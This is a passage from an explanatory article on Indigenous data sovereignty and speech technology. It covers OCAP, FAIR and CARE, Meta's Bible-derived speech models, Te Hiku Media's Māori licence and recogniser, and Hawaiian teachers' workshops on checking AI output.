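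Much of this is based on OCAP, a set of principles that First Nations in Canada developed for information about themselves. *Ownership* means that a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns private information. *Control* means that it can direct how others collect and use the information, and *access* means that it can see the information no matter who holds it. *Possession* means physically holding the data, which makes the other principles easier to enforce. A community whose New Testament is on a foreign Christian ministry's website can usually listen to it, but may not own, control or possess it.

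The statement also includes a question for companies about whether they follow FAIR and CARE, two other sets of principles that can conflict. FAIR encourages researchers to make data easy to find, obtain and reuse. CARE, developed by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, stresses collective benefit and a people's authority to control its data. Releasing a speech model to everyone fits FAIR fairly well but may violate OCAP.

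Meta's paper already answers a few of the statement's ten questions for companies. One is where the data came from, and the paper names the Bible sites. Another is whether qualified speakers judge the models before release, and Meta's raters did not need to speak the languages. The question about consent is harder because, under the statement, companies should ask both copyright holders and Indigenous communities. A national Bible Society often owns a Bible translation, so a company could get the society's permission without asking anyone who speaks the language. For an old missionary text that is out of copyright, the law may not require the company to ask anyone.

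The demand for full community ownership has drawbacks. A company has less reason to pay for a model it cannot keep, and the community would have to store and maintain it. Some languages have no organisation that can speak for everyone who uses them. The paper raises part of this problem in its question about how companies verify that the speakers they work with have the authority to share what belongs to the community.

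The disagreement is largely about what should happen when nobody has said yes or no. Meta's approach makes technology available unless somebody objects, and objections usually come too late to prevent it. Under the statement's rules, communities without an organised language authority might wait a long time for any technology. Even people who want machine translation often care about this, such as the Yucatec Maya speakers who supported it but worried about who would control the data.

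### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, owned by five local tribes. It had decades of recorded interviews with Māori speakers and wanted help transcribing them. It has built its own speech technology under its own rules. Keoni Mahelona, who works there, contributed to the 2026 statement.

In 2018 Te Hiku ran a competition in which community groups recorded Māori speakers reading phrases aloud. In ten days about 2,500 people produced more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to train a speech recogniser that got roughly 86% of words right, and later reported 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori with English. These figures are not directly comparable with Meta's, which count characters. But Te Hiku's contributors knew why they were recording, and people who speak the language could judge the result.

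Te Hiku controls access to its recordings through a *kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. It presents itself as the recordings' guardian, not their owner. People who want to use them have to ask, and their project has to respect Māori values and benefit Māori. Te Hiku does not use an ordinary open licence because large companies have far more engineers and computers than Māori organisations and would gain the most from free data. It also turned down an American company that wanted to buy recordings.

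The licence binds only people who go to Te Hiku for data. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, handles Māori because OpenAI trained it on audio from the web. Māori is an official language with broadcasters, schools and government funding, and well over 100,000 people can speak it. A community of 700 speakers could adopt the same licence, but it would struggle to collect 300 hours of speech in ten days.

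### Checking AI with teachers in Hawaiʻi

Communities can organise checks of a model's output without owning the model. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held workshops on this with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu. Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and one of the two host schools has a programme taught in Hawaiian. All but one of the educators had used AI, 15 had used it in teaching, and about 40% had used it for tasks involving Hawaiian culture, including translation.

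In the four one-hour workshops, held in March 2025, participants reported AI text in Hawaiian that left out the *ʻokina*, a mark that stands for a consonant, or used phrases that nobody would put in a letter. One had asked ChatGPT to organise a year's traditional stories and found that it had confused two about the demigod Māui. Bible teams test drafts with speakers hoping to catch errors like these.

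The teachers did not all notice the same problems. The researchers showed them an AI-written maths puzzle about picking pineapples. Many found it offensive because plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some participants in one workshop saw no bias in it. The AI also produced a wrong picture of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, and participants in the same workshop had never heard of one. Many teachers in Hawaiʻi have recently moved from the mainland, so asking any available teacher to approve AI output would not be enough.

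The researchers combined the participants' ideas into a design for a browser extension. Teachers could look up who wrote a source and who had taught that person, because some of them judge traditional knowledge by its line of teachers. They could flag a doubtful answer to a more experienced member of the community. Other teachers and students could search a shared database of these reports.

This would restore something like the consultant's check and local approval, with local people in both roles. But it is only a design, and nobody has tested whether busy teachers would use it. The researchers also want the reports to stay on local computers, because participants feared that outsiders would misuse Hawaiian material. The company that runs the model would therefore never see the corrections, and the model would keep making the same mistakes.

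Zhao and colleagues found no agreement on who should run the tool. One workshop favoured state education officials, such as the Office of Hawaiian Education. Another wanted no government or political involvement, and a third was interested in letting each school manage its own.
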